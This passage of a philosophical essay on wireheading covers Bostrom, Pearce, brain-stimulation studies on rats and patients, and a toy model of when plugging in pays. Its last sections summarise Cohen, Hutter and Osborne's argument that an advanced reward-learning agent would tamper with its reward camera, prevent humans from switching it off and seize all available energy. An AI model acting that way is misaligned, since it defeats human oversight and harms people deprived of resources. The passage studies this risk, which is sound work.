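Alexander's point answers the common complaint that wireheading would feel empty. Someone can still object that the feeling of meaning would be mistaken because nothing meaningful had happened, and that it would seem, in Alexander's words, "like cheating". A hedonist can't make that objection, because she thinks an induced sense of meaning is worth only the pleasure in it. On her view, the woman who keeps her promise to her grandmother is no better off than one who merely feels as if she had.

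The later layers of Bostrom's scheme are for people who want to avoid cheating, some of whom have stricter standards than others. Those who object only to bare pleasure might spend their time enjoying art or drinking tea. Bostrom thinks a person could exhaust what Shakespeare has to offer, but that her 162,330th cup of tea might be as good as one she had a century earlier. People who also want a chance of failure can play games and climb mountains. Those who need to make a real difference to others are much harder to satisfy. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that a friend could pledge to be sad unless you reached the summit of Everest, so that your climb would spare him the sadness. Alexander finds this "a little gimmicky".

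He also doubts that sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could use a woman's genes and exercise regime to predict exactly what she would lift in two years, the result would depend only on who had missed training sessions. Religious ritual might likewise become an administrative chore if everyone knew for certain how a god rewarded each act of worship.

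Alexander likes only one of the book's suggestions without reservation, a brief proposal for zones where the machines won't help. A climber who fell there would really die. Someone who values courage, or who thinks a climb counts only if it is dangerous, would have to bring back threats that her civilization had long worked to remove. Alexander asks what should happen if an injured climber shouted from a crevasse that she had changed her mind. A rescue service would make the danger less real, but leaving her to die because of her earlier wish would be hard to defend.

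Hammerton is more concerned about how the layers compare. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which nobody in Bostrom's world could do if all human effort were redundant. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough, and that great pleasure and beauty could make up for any loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, which we would need to know before deciding that the exchange was worthwhile. He adds that Bostrom doesn't properly defend his own theory of meaning against rivals such as Metz's.

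Hedonism avoids having to weigh pleasure against meaning because it gives meaning no value of its own. But someone who isn't already a hedonist will want to know why meaning has no such value, and the amount of pleasure on offer doesn't explain that.

### Why a safe person would keep her worse days

In a dangerous world, even a hedonist has a strong reason to prefer Pearce's gradients to constant bliss, because she needs to notice trouble. Pearce says that gradients would allow "universe maintenance", and that people who enjoyed endless orgasm would be at an evolutionary disadvantage. But if machines do the maintenance and no threats remain, the lower moods seem like a waste. A woman who spends equal time at every level from 70 to 90 has an average mood of 80. If 90 is the highest level her brain can reach, constant bliss would raise her average by 10.

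Pearce's argument against pain makes the difficulty worse. He observes that robots work efficiently without nasty feelings, so a device could detect and react to an injury without causing pain. He also suggests that implants could supply a pessimist's caution without the gloom. But if an unfelt signal can replace a drop from 6 to −9, it can replace a drop from 86 to 71 just as well. A hedonist who wanted only the information would leave all the signalling to the device and stay at 90. This would make her less intelligent, as Pearce might object, but a hedonist values her intelligence only for the pleasure it brings.

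A hedonist might keep some variation if constant pleasure didn't stay pleasant. In *The Other Side of Happiness*, Bastian (2018) criticizes Pearce's project, arguing that pleasure depends on contrast with pain. Pearce replies that people with chronic depression can spend nearly their whole lives below hedonic zero and still know they are suffering, and he sees no reason why happiness should need contrast if misery doesn't. If Bastian were right, the hedonist would still want only as many bad days as increased her pleasure overall. For example, if the pleasure from constant stimulation fell from 90 to 75, she would do better with pleasure that varied around an average of 80. Brain research would have to establish whether it does fade.

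Pearce's view of computers provides a further reason. He thinks digital machines can never be conscious, so they could do chemistry but never find out how a new state of mind feels. If he is right, a conscious being would have to explore the possible pleasures and compare them, and it couldn't compare them if they all felt equally good. A hedonist can accept this reason even in complete safety, but it would justify having only a few explorers. Everyone else could stay at 90 and wait for the results, and the explorers could join them after finding the best state.

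Pearce thinks a classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of pleasure over pain, seems committed to turning all the matter she can reach into "utilitronium", matter that feels as much bliss as possible and does nothing else. Self-replicating probes would spread it between galaxies at close to the speed of light. He proposes a compromise in which a small island of minds keeps its gradients of bliss and the rest of the reachable universe becomes utilitronium. He suspects most people would mind this no more than losing a rock on the far side of the moon. But a strict classical utilitarian would object to the island, since it would contain less pleasure than the same matter could produce.

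Pearce is a negative utilitarian, so he thinks that preventing suffering is what matters morally. He can leave the island alone, because nobody on it suffers. But that gives him no reason to prefer gradients of bliss to constant bliss, since nobody suffers in constant bliss either. On one version of his view, which he discusses with Joy, happiness breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering. Neither gradients nor constant bliss contains any suffering, so this version favours constant bliss. He could still want some people to stay alert in case there is suffering on other planets that they could relieve. That duty would end once they had relieved it or established that they couldn't.

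People who aren't hedonists have a simpler reason to keep some days worse than others. A historian studying why a city fell has to tell good explanations from bad ones, and she may also want to care about the difference. She could do both if her pleasure level were 72 when she was disappointed and 88 when she was satisfied, and she would still feel better than anyone alive today. Constant bliss would keep her from caring about the difference, even if a device told her which explanation was right.

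Pearce's proposal also makes wireheading less tempting by improving the alternative. Constant bliss at 90 is a gain of 90 units a day over an ordinary life with an average mood of 0, but only 10 over a life of gradients. Someone unsure about hedonism might not think those 10 units are worth the risk. Suppose she values the gradients at 80 whether or not hedonism is true. She values constant bliss at 90 if hedonism is true, but at only 10 if it is false, since she would have given up nearly everything else that was good for her. She should then keep the gradients unless she is more than 87.5% confident in hedonism.

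Pearce expects people to keep choosing higher settings, and asks whether anyone would rather be a "hedonic billionaire" than a "hedonic trillionaire". People might also be tempted to keep raising the bottom of their range. A safe woman whose mood ranges between 70 and 90 could raise her lowest mood to 75, then 80, then 85. Each time she would feel better on average and lose a little information that she no longer needed for her safety. She would have a reason to stop only if she wanted the worse moods for something else, such as minding when her book was going badly.

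## What brain stimulation shows about pleasure and desire

A person safe from external threats can choose constant bliss only if some device can produce it. Premise 2 of the case for wireheading is that direct stimulation gives more pleasure than any activity does. The usual evidence is that rats pressed a lever thousands of times an hour to stimulate their brains, and a few patients behaved in much the same way. But lever pressing shows how much an animal wants the current, not how much it enjoys it, and since the 1990s some neuroscientists have argued that many of these rats and patients may have enjoyed it very little.

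### Rats at the pedal

In 1953 James Olds, a psychologist at McGill University, occasionally pressed a button to send a quarter-second of current through a wire in a rat's brain as the rat wandered around an open enclosure. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *James Olds* (1999), he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last shock. He and Peter Milner then let rats switch on the current themselves. Olds and Milner (1954) reported in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* that current to the septal area, deep in the front part of the brain, acted as a reward, in the sense that rats repeated whatever produced it.

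In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) placed rats in a box with a pedal. Each press delivered at most half a second of current to the brain, so a rat had to let go and press again to get more. Without any current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening. After that, they stepped on it about five times an hour. With a rewarding current, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour. The rate depended heavily on where the electrode was.

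| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Midbrain (part of the tegmentum) | up to 7,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Preoptic area | up to about 3,000 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |

Olds inferred that the rate of pressing probably depended on how many layers of "reward" cells surrounded the tip of the wire, because a stronger current reaches cells farther from the tip. On this explanation, these figures are not a scale of pleasure. In one part of the septal area, rats reached their full rate at 10 microamperes and pressed no faster when he raised the current to 150. Stimulation in some other places was unpleasant. In an early experiment with 76 electrodes, rats sought the current at 36 sites and avoided it at 11, and at the other 29 it did not change their behavior.

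Olds also tested whether pressing was just a compulsion caused by being in a small box by putting the pedal at the end of a maze. Hungry rats learned the maze almost as fast for current as other hungry rats did for food. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on the first day and 12 seconds on the fourth. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the next pedal. Well-fed rats put up with more pain to get the current than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours did to get food.

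These tests show that the rats remembered the current and worked to get it, rather than pressing by accident or out of restlessness. That doesn't prove they enjoyed it, since a person may go to some trouble to get a cigarette and then hardly notice smoking it.

### Why some rats starved

Olds wrote in 1956 that a hungry rat often ignored food "in favor of the pleasure of stimulating itself electrically" (quoted in Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015, *Pleasure systems in the brain*). Popular accounts often add that the rats pressed the lever until they starved.

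Some rats did choose brain stimulation over food to the point of starvation, but retellings tend to omit that the experimenters offered the two together for only a limited time each day. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, studied deprived rats that could press a bar for food while stimulation was also available. A rat that spent the whole session on stimulation could not make up the missed meal afterwards.

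Suppose the session lasts an hour, food is available only during it, and a rat needs 20 minutes to eat enough. To survive, the rat has to give up a third of its time with the current. If food were available all day, it could press for the full hour and eat later. The rats presumably didn't know that repeatedly missing meals would kill them, so their deaths are poor evidence that they preferred the current to staying alive. The finding is still remarkable because they chose the current over food while they were hungry.

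In a secure world, a machine could feed the rat through a tube, but we still wouldn't know whether the rat felt pleasure.

### Heath's patients

People can describe what electrical brain stimulation feels like. In the 1950s and 1960s Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University in New Orleans, put electrodes in the brains of institutionalized patients who had depression, schizophrenia and other conditions. He often gave them a box with a button to stimulate themselves.

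The best-known patient was a 24-year-old man whom the reports call B-19. He had epilepsy and had been in hospital repeatedly with suicidal depression. Moan and Heath (1972) say in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* that he reported pleasure, euphoria, relaxation, confidence and sexual interest. On three occasions he pressed the stimulation button 1,200, 1,500 and 900 times, and he protested when the staff took the box away, according to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*.

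B-19 is the best human evidence for premise 2, because he both wanted the current and said it felt good. But Heath was stimulating B-19, a gay man, to try to make him heterosexual, and supplied a female prostitute as part of the treatment. B-19 was suicidal and depended on his doctors for care, so it is hard to believe he was free to refuse. Baumeister (2000) recounts in *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program* that nearly all published accounts of the Tulane work praised it for almost twenty years, and that sharp public criticism began only in the early 1970s.

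The ethical failings also weaken the evidence. Moan and Heath hoped that stimulation would arouse B-19 and change his behaviour, and he had good reason to tell them what they hoped to hear. He may well have been telling the truth, but a defender of wireheading who cites his case is relying on one very unhappy patient, as described by the people who were trying to change him.

Other patients pressed often without getting much pleasure. In *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, the physiologist José Delgado describes a man with narcolepsy who had a small stimulator for seventeen weeks. It counted how often he used each of several electrodes. He most often stimulated the one in the septal area. He said it made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and was often impatient and anxious. This stimulation also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, so he had a reason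 to press the button even if he got no pleasure from it.

In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate parts of their brains at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure.

### A woman who asked for limits

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, which relays sensations from the body. The current gave her erotic sensations. It also weakened and numbed the left side of her body, and while it was on she did worse on verbal tests and better on spatial ones.

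At her worst, the patient used the stimulator all day. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes her doctors' account, which says she stopped washing, neglected her family and developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. She often tampered with the device to increase the current. Sometimes she begged for limits on her access, then soon demanded the device back. In the last two years the account covers, she also had frequent anxiety attacks, felt detached from herself and did almost nothing.

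The sensations may have been pleasant, and a better device might have given her the pleasure without the anxiety. But she was very different from Cannon's imaginary wirehead, for whom every moment is better than any alternative. A hedonist who weighed her anxiety against her pleasure might conclude that she would have been better off without the stimulator.

Security would have helped her only a little. Nurses could have treated her finger and someone else could have looked after her family, but her anxiety and her craving for more current didn't come from any outside danger.

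### Liking and wanting

Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, thinks that liking a reward and wanting it are different processes in the brain. Liking is the pleasure a reward gives, and wanting is the pull that makes a person or animal seek it out. The two usually go together, and Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought they always did.

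To separate pleasure from desire, researchers needed a measure of liking that didn't depend on an animal's efforts to get something. Castro, Cole and Berridge (2015), in *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger*, describe the one they use, in which an experimenter puts a solution directly into a rat's mouth through a small tube and watches its face. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and they gape and rub their chins when they taste something bitter. Human babies make similar faces.

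These faces depend on more than the flavour. Rats normally gape at very salty water, but when they are short of salt, they react to it as they do to sugar. They also gape at sugar if it has made them ill.

In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used this test on rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region where rats readily stimulate themselves. The current made the rats eat more than four times as much as usual. But they showed no more signs of liking than before when they tasted sugar, and if anything a few more signs of disgust, which suggests that the current didn't make them eat more by making food taste better.

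Electrodes of this kind make the brain release dopamine, a chemical that many scientists once thought produced pleasure. When researchers destroyed about 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains, the animals lost all interest in eating, but they reacted to sugar in the mouth as before. People with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, still rate sweet tastes as highly as other people do. Drugs that suppress dopamine make people want cocaine less without making them like it less.

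Too much dopamine activity can have the opposite effect. Berridge says at least 15% of Parkinson's patients on certain newer drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping, especially at high doses. They don't seem to get any extra pleasure from these activities, and the compulsions typically decline when doctors reduce the dose.

If electrodes mainly increase wanting, an animal could press a lever thousands of times an hour and enjoy it very little. Most people have had a mild version of this experience, perhaps while finishing a bag of crisps they no longer enjoyed. Berridge and Kringelbach conclude that most so-called pleasure electrodes produced wanting without real pleasure.

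### Could the patients have been wrong?

The experiment with sugar doesn't quite prove this conclusion. The current might have been pleasant in itself without making the sugar taste better, just as enjoying a concert doesn't necessarily make a peppermint taste better. Berridge and Kringelbach accept this, so they went back to the old reports on human patients.

B-19's reported euphoria is the obvious difficulty for them. They suggest that strong wanting can make everything seem attractive and that people may mistake this state for pleasure. They offer this idea mainly to explain why cocaine feels so good even though dopamine doesn't cause pleasure, but say it may apply to electrodes too. Their other explanation for cocaine is that it indirectly releases the brain's own opioids, which do produce pleasure. If an electrode did the same, B-19 could have been right about how he felt.

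Hedonists should be uneasy about the suggestion that he was mistaken, because if a man can spend hours believing he is in bliss when he is only craving more, introspection is less reliable than Sinhababu's argument for hedonism requires. A hedonist might reply that introspection works in clear cases, such as the pain of a burned hand, and fails only in strange ones. But wireheading is a strange case, so the hedonist would still have trouble knowing whether a particular electrode gave its user any pleasure.

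Other scientists emphasize the similarities between electrode stimulation and ordinary rewards. In *Hippocampal Discoveries*, Rolls recalls finding that the sites in primates' brains where stimulation is rewarding form a connected system, so stimulating any one of them activates cells in the others. In *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980) examined 764 cells in monkeys that responded to rewarding stimulation. About 104 (13.6%) also responded to the sight or taste of food. The connected system includes the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. Berridge and Kringelbach think activity in one part of that region follows people's reported pleasure more closely than activity almost anywhere else. It would be surprising if stimulation that reached this system never produced pleasure. But a hungry monkey that sees a banana wants it before tasting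 it, so some of the 104 cells may have had more to do with wanting than with pleasure.

Scientists also disagree about whether rats' facial expressions are evidence of feeling. Joseph LeDoux, who studies fear, argues that science can't determine what animals feel, and he assumes that their reactions are unconscious until someone proves otherwise. Berridge answers that we can't be certain about other people's feelings either, but he agrees that the reactions he measures can occur without conscious pleasure. How often a rat licks its paws may not show how much pleasure it feels.

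A 2023 review, *Ventral pallidal regulation of motivated behaviors and reinforcement*, still distinguishes wanting from liking, attributing wanting mainly to dopamine and liking mainly to the brain's own opioids. Researchers agree much less about what people with implanted electrodes felt.

### Deep brain stimulation today

Doctors now routinely use implanted electrodes to treat movement disorders. According to The New York Review of Books, most histories trace the modern technique to France in the 1980s, where Alim Louis Benabid's team used it for chronic pain and the tremors of Parkinson's disease. Researchers have since tried it for depression and, with mixed results, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, Tourette's syndrome, anorexia and addiction. Some thrifty patients have become compulsive gamblers, and some elderly ones have developed an overwhelming sex drive. These side effects sound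 more like an increase in wanting than in pleasure.

Small errors in position can have serious effects. Doctors treating a 65-year-old woman for Parkinson's disease found a place where stimulation relieved her symptoms. When they stimulated two millimetres lower, she became severely depressed, and she recovered when they stopped.

Even a perfect treatment for depression would be limited evidence for premise 2. If it raised a patient's usual mood from −6 to 2 on Pearce's scale, she would benefit enormously, but she would only be about as happy as a typical person without electrodes.

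Many depressed people still enjoy sweet tastes and similar pleasures when they have them, so part of what they have lost may be the motivation to seek things out. An electrode that restored this motivation might lead a depressed woman to cook again and telephone her sister. The cooking and the calls would then make her happier, and if she gave them up to lie still with the current on, she might lose most of the electrode's benefit.

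### Whether the pleasure lasts

An animal is satiated when it has had enough for now, as after a meal. It becomes tolerant when the same dose has less effect than before. Wireheading would have to avoid or limit both to give more pleasure over a lifetime than ordinary activities do.

Olds found that whether rats got enough stimulation depended on where the electrode was. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes farther forward slowed down. One that pressed 1,000 times in its usual daily one-hour session pressed only about that many times in total when it had 24 hours. The common claim that animals never get enough stimulation is therefore true only of some parts of the brain.

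He saw little sign of tolerance in the rats that had one hour of stimulation a day. At high currents they usually kept up the same rate for as many months as he tested them, and one gave the same pattern of results every day for eight months. These results fit Taylor's claim, based on the human cases, that nobody had seen tolerance.

But a user may keep pressing steadily even as her pleasure declines. Berridge thinks that in some people, repeated use of an addictive drug makes the dopamine system increasingly reactive, and that this change can last for years after they stop. Meanwhile, the systems that produce pleasure may become less responsive. Such people want the drug more as they come to like it less. If electrodes had the same effect, a user might get 50 units of pleasure a day in her first year and 10 in her fifth, yet press more often in the fifth. Anyone who judged the device by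 the number of presses would wrongly conclude that it was getting better.

Nobody has shown that this happens with electrodes. The woman with the thalamic electrode kept trying to increase the current, which could mean that the pleasure was fading, that her craving was growing, or both. People might keep using a device that no longer gave them pleasure, so a scheme such as Gómez-Emilsson's rotation of euphorias would have to be judged by how they felt over many years.

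### What a better device could do

These findings concern existing electrodes, while the argument for wireheading concerns a secure world that may be centuries away. Its inhabitants might have much better methods, and some research suggests what these could be.

Berridge and his colleagues have found several small "hotspots" in rats' brains where the right drug increases liking. One is in the nucleus accumbens, part of the forebrain. Injecting an opioid there at least doubled the signs of liking that rats showed when they tasted sugar. The hotspot is about a cubic millimetre, a tenth of the nucleus accumbens, and the researchers think its human equivalent might be about a cubic centimetre. The same drug in a "coldspot" farther back cut the rats' liking by half, although it could still make them want food. Dopamine in the hotspot increased wanting but not liking.

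A device would therefore need to stimulate the right place in the right way, and probably several places at once. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens works together with another in the ventral pallidum, a neighbouring region. If researchers block opioids in either hotspot, stimulating the other no longer increases liking. An ordinary electrode seems poorly suited to this because it sends current to all the cells around its tip, but future engineers might solve the problem.

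Brain scans give premise 2 some support in principle. Food, sex, music and the company of friends activate many of the same brain regions. If they all produce pleasure through one system, a device that controlled that system might produce as much pleasure as any of them. Scans can't show whether the device could produce more, or whether finer measurements would reveal separate systems.

The hotspot experiments also suggest that such a device could be used to enhance other pleasures. In the main tests, the drug made sugar more pleasant to rats as they tasted it. Rats also came to prefer places where they had received the drug, so it may have been rewarding without sugar, but place preference measures what an animal seeks, which may differ from what it enjoys. If the technique works mainly by enhancing other pleasures, a secure person would do better to use it during something she already enjoys,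 such as dinner with friends, than by itself.

Whatever the method, its makers would need a way to tell pleasure from craving. They couldn't rely on how often people pressed a button or how much they praised the device while the current was on. They could start by removing the button and giving the current on a fixed schedule, so that nobody had to seek it. Then they could switch it off long enough for any craving to fade, and ask people whether they had enjoyed it and how it compared with the best days of their ordinary lives. Memory is fallible and craving might last for years, so this test would be imperfect.

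## How threats change one agent's calculation

Suppose engineers built a device that passed every test for real pleasure. A hedonist would still have to estimate how long she would enjoy it, since a few weeks of bliss may be worth less than a long ordinary life. She could then use simple arithmetic to work out how much danger she could accept.

### How much danger is too much

The model here is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A way of living is worth *v* units a year to the person living it. Each year there is a fixed chance *h*, the hazard, that it ends, and after that she gets nothing. With a hazard of 0.01 it lasts 100 years on average, and in general it lasts 1/*h* years, so its expected total value is

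*v* / *h*.

Ruth is an egoist who values only pleasure. She gets 1 unit of pleasure a year from an active life and would get 10 from wireheading, but a wirehead is easier to rob or kill.

| Ruth's choice | Value a year | Yearly hazard | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active life | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Wireheading in a dangerous place | 10 | 0.2 | 50 |
| Wireheading in a safer place | 10 | 0.02 | 500 |

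If she plugged in at the dangerous place, she would survive five years on average, which is too short to be worthwhile even at ten times the pleasure. In the safer place she would still live only half as long on average as if she stayed active, but she should plug in. She would break even at a hazard of 0.1. A device that is ten times as pleasant as ordinary life is worth using if it is less than ten times as dangerous as ordinary life.

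Premise 4 of the case for wireheading, that nothing remains to secure, therefore requires much more safety than Ruth needs for wireheading to be rational. In a secure end-state, she couldn't reduce any threat by staying alert. She would face the same hazard whether she stayed alert or wireheaded, so she should choose whichever was more pleasant.

A general improvement in safety wouldn't change her decision. If better medicine halved both hazards in the dangerous place, active life would be worth 200 and wireheading 100, and she should still refuse. For wireheading to be rational, she needs protection that works as well for people who aren't paying attention as for people who are.

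The happier she already is in ordinary life, the closer she has to be to a secure end-state before wireheading makes sense. If Pearce's reforms gave her an average mood of 80 and constant bliss would give her 90, wireheading would be only 1.125 times as pleasant. With a hazard of 0.01 in active life, she should refuse unless the hazard of wireheading was below 0.01125.

Someone who thinks pleasure is worth nothing without friends or work would set *v* at zero for wireheading. Zero divided by any hazard is zero, so no amount of security would persuade them to wirehead.

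Danger can give someone with less extreme views a reason to wirehead that he would not have in safety. Suppose a man values a year of wireheading at 0.5 and a year of active life at 1. In a secure end-state, he should refuse to wirehead. But if his city is at war, his hazard might be 0.05 above ground and 0.01 in a deep shelter that has room only for people lying still. Active life is then worth 20 to him and wireheading is worth 50, so he should wirehead until the war ends.

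### How long to wait

Ruth could also make herself safer before she plugs in. Suppose that fifty years of work on shelters and repair machines would cut the hazard of wireheading from 0.02 to 0.001. Her hazard while she works is 0.01 a year, so she has about a 60.5% chance of surviving the fifty years. The wireheading that follows is worth

0.605 × 10 / 0.001 ≈ 6,050.

The working years add about 40 units of ordinary pleasure, so waiting is worth about 6,100 units, compared with 500 for plugging in now. She has almost a 40% chance of dying before she wireheads, so a very cautious person might take the 500.

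After those fifty years, she must decide whether to work another year. Plugging in at once would be worth 10,000. If another year of work would cut the later hazard by 2%, to 0.00098, waiting would be worth about 10,103, even allowing for the chance that she dies during the year. If it would cut the hazard by only 0.5%, waiting would be worth about 9,951. She should stop working when another year would cut the later hazard by a smaller percentage than, roughly, her chance of dying during that year.

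Whether she ever reaches that point depends on how quickly the improvements shrink. People usually make the easy ones first. Suppose the hazard of wireheading halves each time total safety work doubles, and earlier generations brought it down to 0.02 with fifty years of work. Another fifty years would bring it to 0.01, and halving it again would take a hundred more. If Ruth's hazard while working stays at 0.01, she should plug in after about 60 years.

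But shelters and repair machines would presumably protect her while she was still working. Suppose her own hazard is always half that of a wirehead, so the two fall together. In the first year, her work lowers the later hazard by about 2%, and her own hazard is 1%. Fifty years later, the figures are 1% and 0.5%. The improvement is always worth the risk of waiting, so plugging in later would be better than plugging in on any date she chooses. If she kept postponing it for that reason, she would never get the pleasure she was working to protect. No date maximizes expected value, so she would have to choose one that seemed good enough.

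This puzzle arises only if work can bring the hazard as close to zero as she likes. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that nobody can prevent. Waiting then carries a risk that she can't remove, and she should plug in after about 370,000 years. By then a wirehead's hazard would be about 3.7 in a million. Work could still reduce most of this, but too slowly to justify waiting longer. Ruth should therefore plug in before she reaches a secure end-state, though much later than most people attracted to wireheading would have in mind.

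### Agents that can defend their reward while enjoying it

Ruth has to wait because she can't work and wirehead at the same time, but an artificial agent might be able to do both. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns from rewards would probably take control of them. Michael Cohen explains the argument's six assumptions in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. They are roughly as follows:

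1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of possible explanations for where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it tests an explanation if the answer is worth the cost of the test.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the explanation its designers intended.
4. Testing is cheap.
5. The agent can act in enough different ways that some course of action would probably let it take over the world.
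6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win.

The first four explain why the agent would tamper with its reward, for much the same reason that Ring and Orseau's agent would use the delusion box. In Cohen's example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so the agent can't tell which one to increase. It puts a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera, and its reward matches the paper. From then on it tries to control what the camera sees.

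Cohen doesn't think every agent would do this. A program that only plays chess would break the third assumption, because "I get reward for winning" is a far simpler explanation than one involving computers and a planet called Earth. He also says he has designed an agent that breaks the second.

The fifth and sixth assumptions concern what happens next. If the agent only taped a 1 over the lens, people would notice and switch it off, so it would have to stop them first. Even with no people left, an asteroid or a cosmic ray might damage the camera. In an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter write that the agent could always use more energy to reduce such risks. People need energy too, if only to grow food. They conclude that there would be none left for us to live on, because the agent would win any contest for energy.

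The improvements could be tiny. Cohen imagines an agent whose chance of getting the maximum reward for the next million years is already 1 − 10⁻⁶. If it could raise this to 1 − 10⁻⁷, it would, even though its chance of failure would fall by less than one in a million. Most people would consider that a waste of energy. Cohen answers that it is unclear how a designer would build our dislike of waste into an agent that chooses its actions only to maximize reward.

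The practical objection to wireheading was that an absorbed being can't defend itself. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* compares Cohen's agent to a heroin addict but notes that, unlike heroin, the reward need not impair the agent's thinking. Ruth gives up 9 units of pleasure when she works for a year, because she could have spent that year wireheading. The agent loses nothing by working, since its reward stays at 1 whether it is building defences or lying idle. It can wirehead without waiting for a secure world and keep working for as long as any precaution would help.

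The claim that more energy would always help is doubtful. Asked why the agent wouldn't simply rewrite its own code, Cohen replied that once it was almost certain of its reward, doing anything for the first time would become less attractive, because something might go wrong. The same seems true of building defences. If the agent's reward has one chance in ten million of failing, and a new wall has one chance in a million of falling on the camera, the agent should not build it. The agent might eventually do very little, but that would hardly help people, because it would probably have taken control of everything by then.

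### Bostrom's two views

Nick Bostrom came to a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014), but he had earlier written about such agents as if they would have nothing left to do. *Superintelligences' motivation* (Bostrom, 1997) considers a system with complete knowledge and control of itself. If its owners offered it pleasure for solving a physics problem, it would see that it could turn on the pleasure directly. After that it wouldn't care about the physics problem "or any other problem for that matter". Bostrom wondered whether such a system could function at all.

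He assumed there that the pleasure could be of "indefinite duration", which leaves out the problem of making it last. In *Superintelligence* he considers a machine designed to maximize its future reward signal. As the philosopher John Danaher summarizes the passage in an essay for IEET, a technology ethics institute, the machine might seize its own reward circuit and hold the signal at full strength. Like an addict who devotes great effort and ingenuity to getting the next fix, it would then take control of all the resources it could to keep the signal high.

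*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent whose aim extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. A being that wanted pleasure only at this moment would have no such reason. It could behave as Bostrom described in 1997, and it might not last long with nobody to protect it.

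### Caring less about the future

Some agents would stop defending themselves because they care much less about later rewards than about earlier ones. In the model, if Ruth values each year about 5% less than the one before, the discount works like an extra hazard of 0.05. Wireheading now is worth 10/0.07, or about 143, while waiting fifty years is worth only about 25, so she should wirehead now. At this discount rate, even perfect safety would be worth no more than 200, so she has little to gain from centuries of work on shelters.

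Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent wouldn't behave as he fears. If it cares about only its next five rewards, for example, even a brief experiment takes up too much of that time. But an ordinary discount is less reassuring when the agent loses nothing by defending itself, because even a precaution that adds a millionth of a unit of reward is then worth taking. The goal in Bostrom's example already discounts future reward, yet he still expects the machine to seize resources.

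A designer can choose an agent's discount rate, but a hedonist can't adopt one just because it would let her plug in sooner. If pleasure is good only because of how it feels, an hour of it should be as good in five hundred years as it is today. Bostrom quotes Derek Parfit's example of a hedonist who cares about all his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, however intelligently the man might plan. Caring less about pleasure because it is further away is much more familiar, but Ruth would also find it hard to justify. She has a good reason to give less weight to pleasure she may not live to enjoy, but the hazard already accounts for that.

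### Having enough

Limiting how much reward an agent can get at any one moment wouldn't be enough to give it a stopping point. The number on Cohen's box never goes above 1, and his agent still wants to see a 1 for ever.

A limit on the total is more promising, but an agent could still keep working to make sure it reaches the limit. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of an agent that wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still gain a little by checking that there are really ten. Bostrom thinks a sensible agent would never become completely certain, so it might build an enormous computer to look for some obscure way it could have miscounted. Similarly, a wirehead who wanted exactly a thousand years of bliss could go on improving her chance of getting them until the thousand years were over.

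The agent might instead aim for a 95% chance of success and then stop. Danaher reports that this doesn't satisfy Bostrom either, because the agent might reach 95% by some method that no person would think of choosing. This should worry anyone designing a machine, but Ruth can see which methods she is choosing. She still needs a reason to stop at 95% if she wants as much pleasure as possible, because a 96% chance of bliss is better.

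Someone deciding when to plug in has a reason to settle for good enough when working for the extra 1% would take away more pleasure than it added. She may have no alternative when every date is worse than a later one. A commenter on the reading guide cites the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people choose a solution that is good enough and go on to the next problem. People usually have other things to do, but an agent that wants only reward and already has it has no next problem, so it may as well keep improving its solution to this one.

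A designer could discourage waste by subtracting a little reward for each unit of energy the agent used. Ordinary agents might then stop early, but an agent that had taken control of its own reward could remove the penalty.

### Do most agents want power?

Bostrom's argument about survival is part of a more general claim called instrumental convergence, which is that some things are useful for almost any aim, so intelligent agents with very different aims will probably pursue them. Survival is one example, and resources are usually another. If the claim is true, even an agent that isn't interested in reward might try to take everything.

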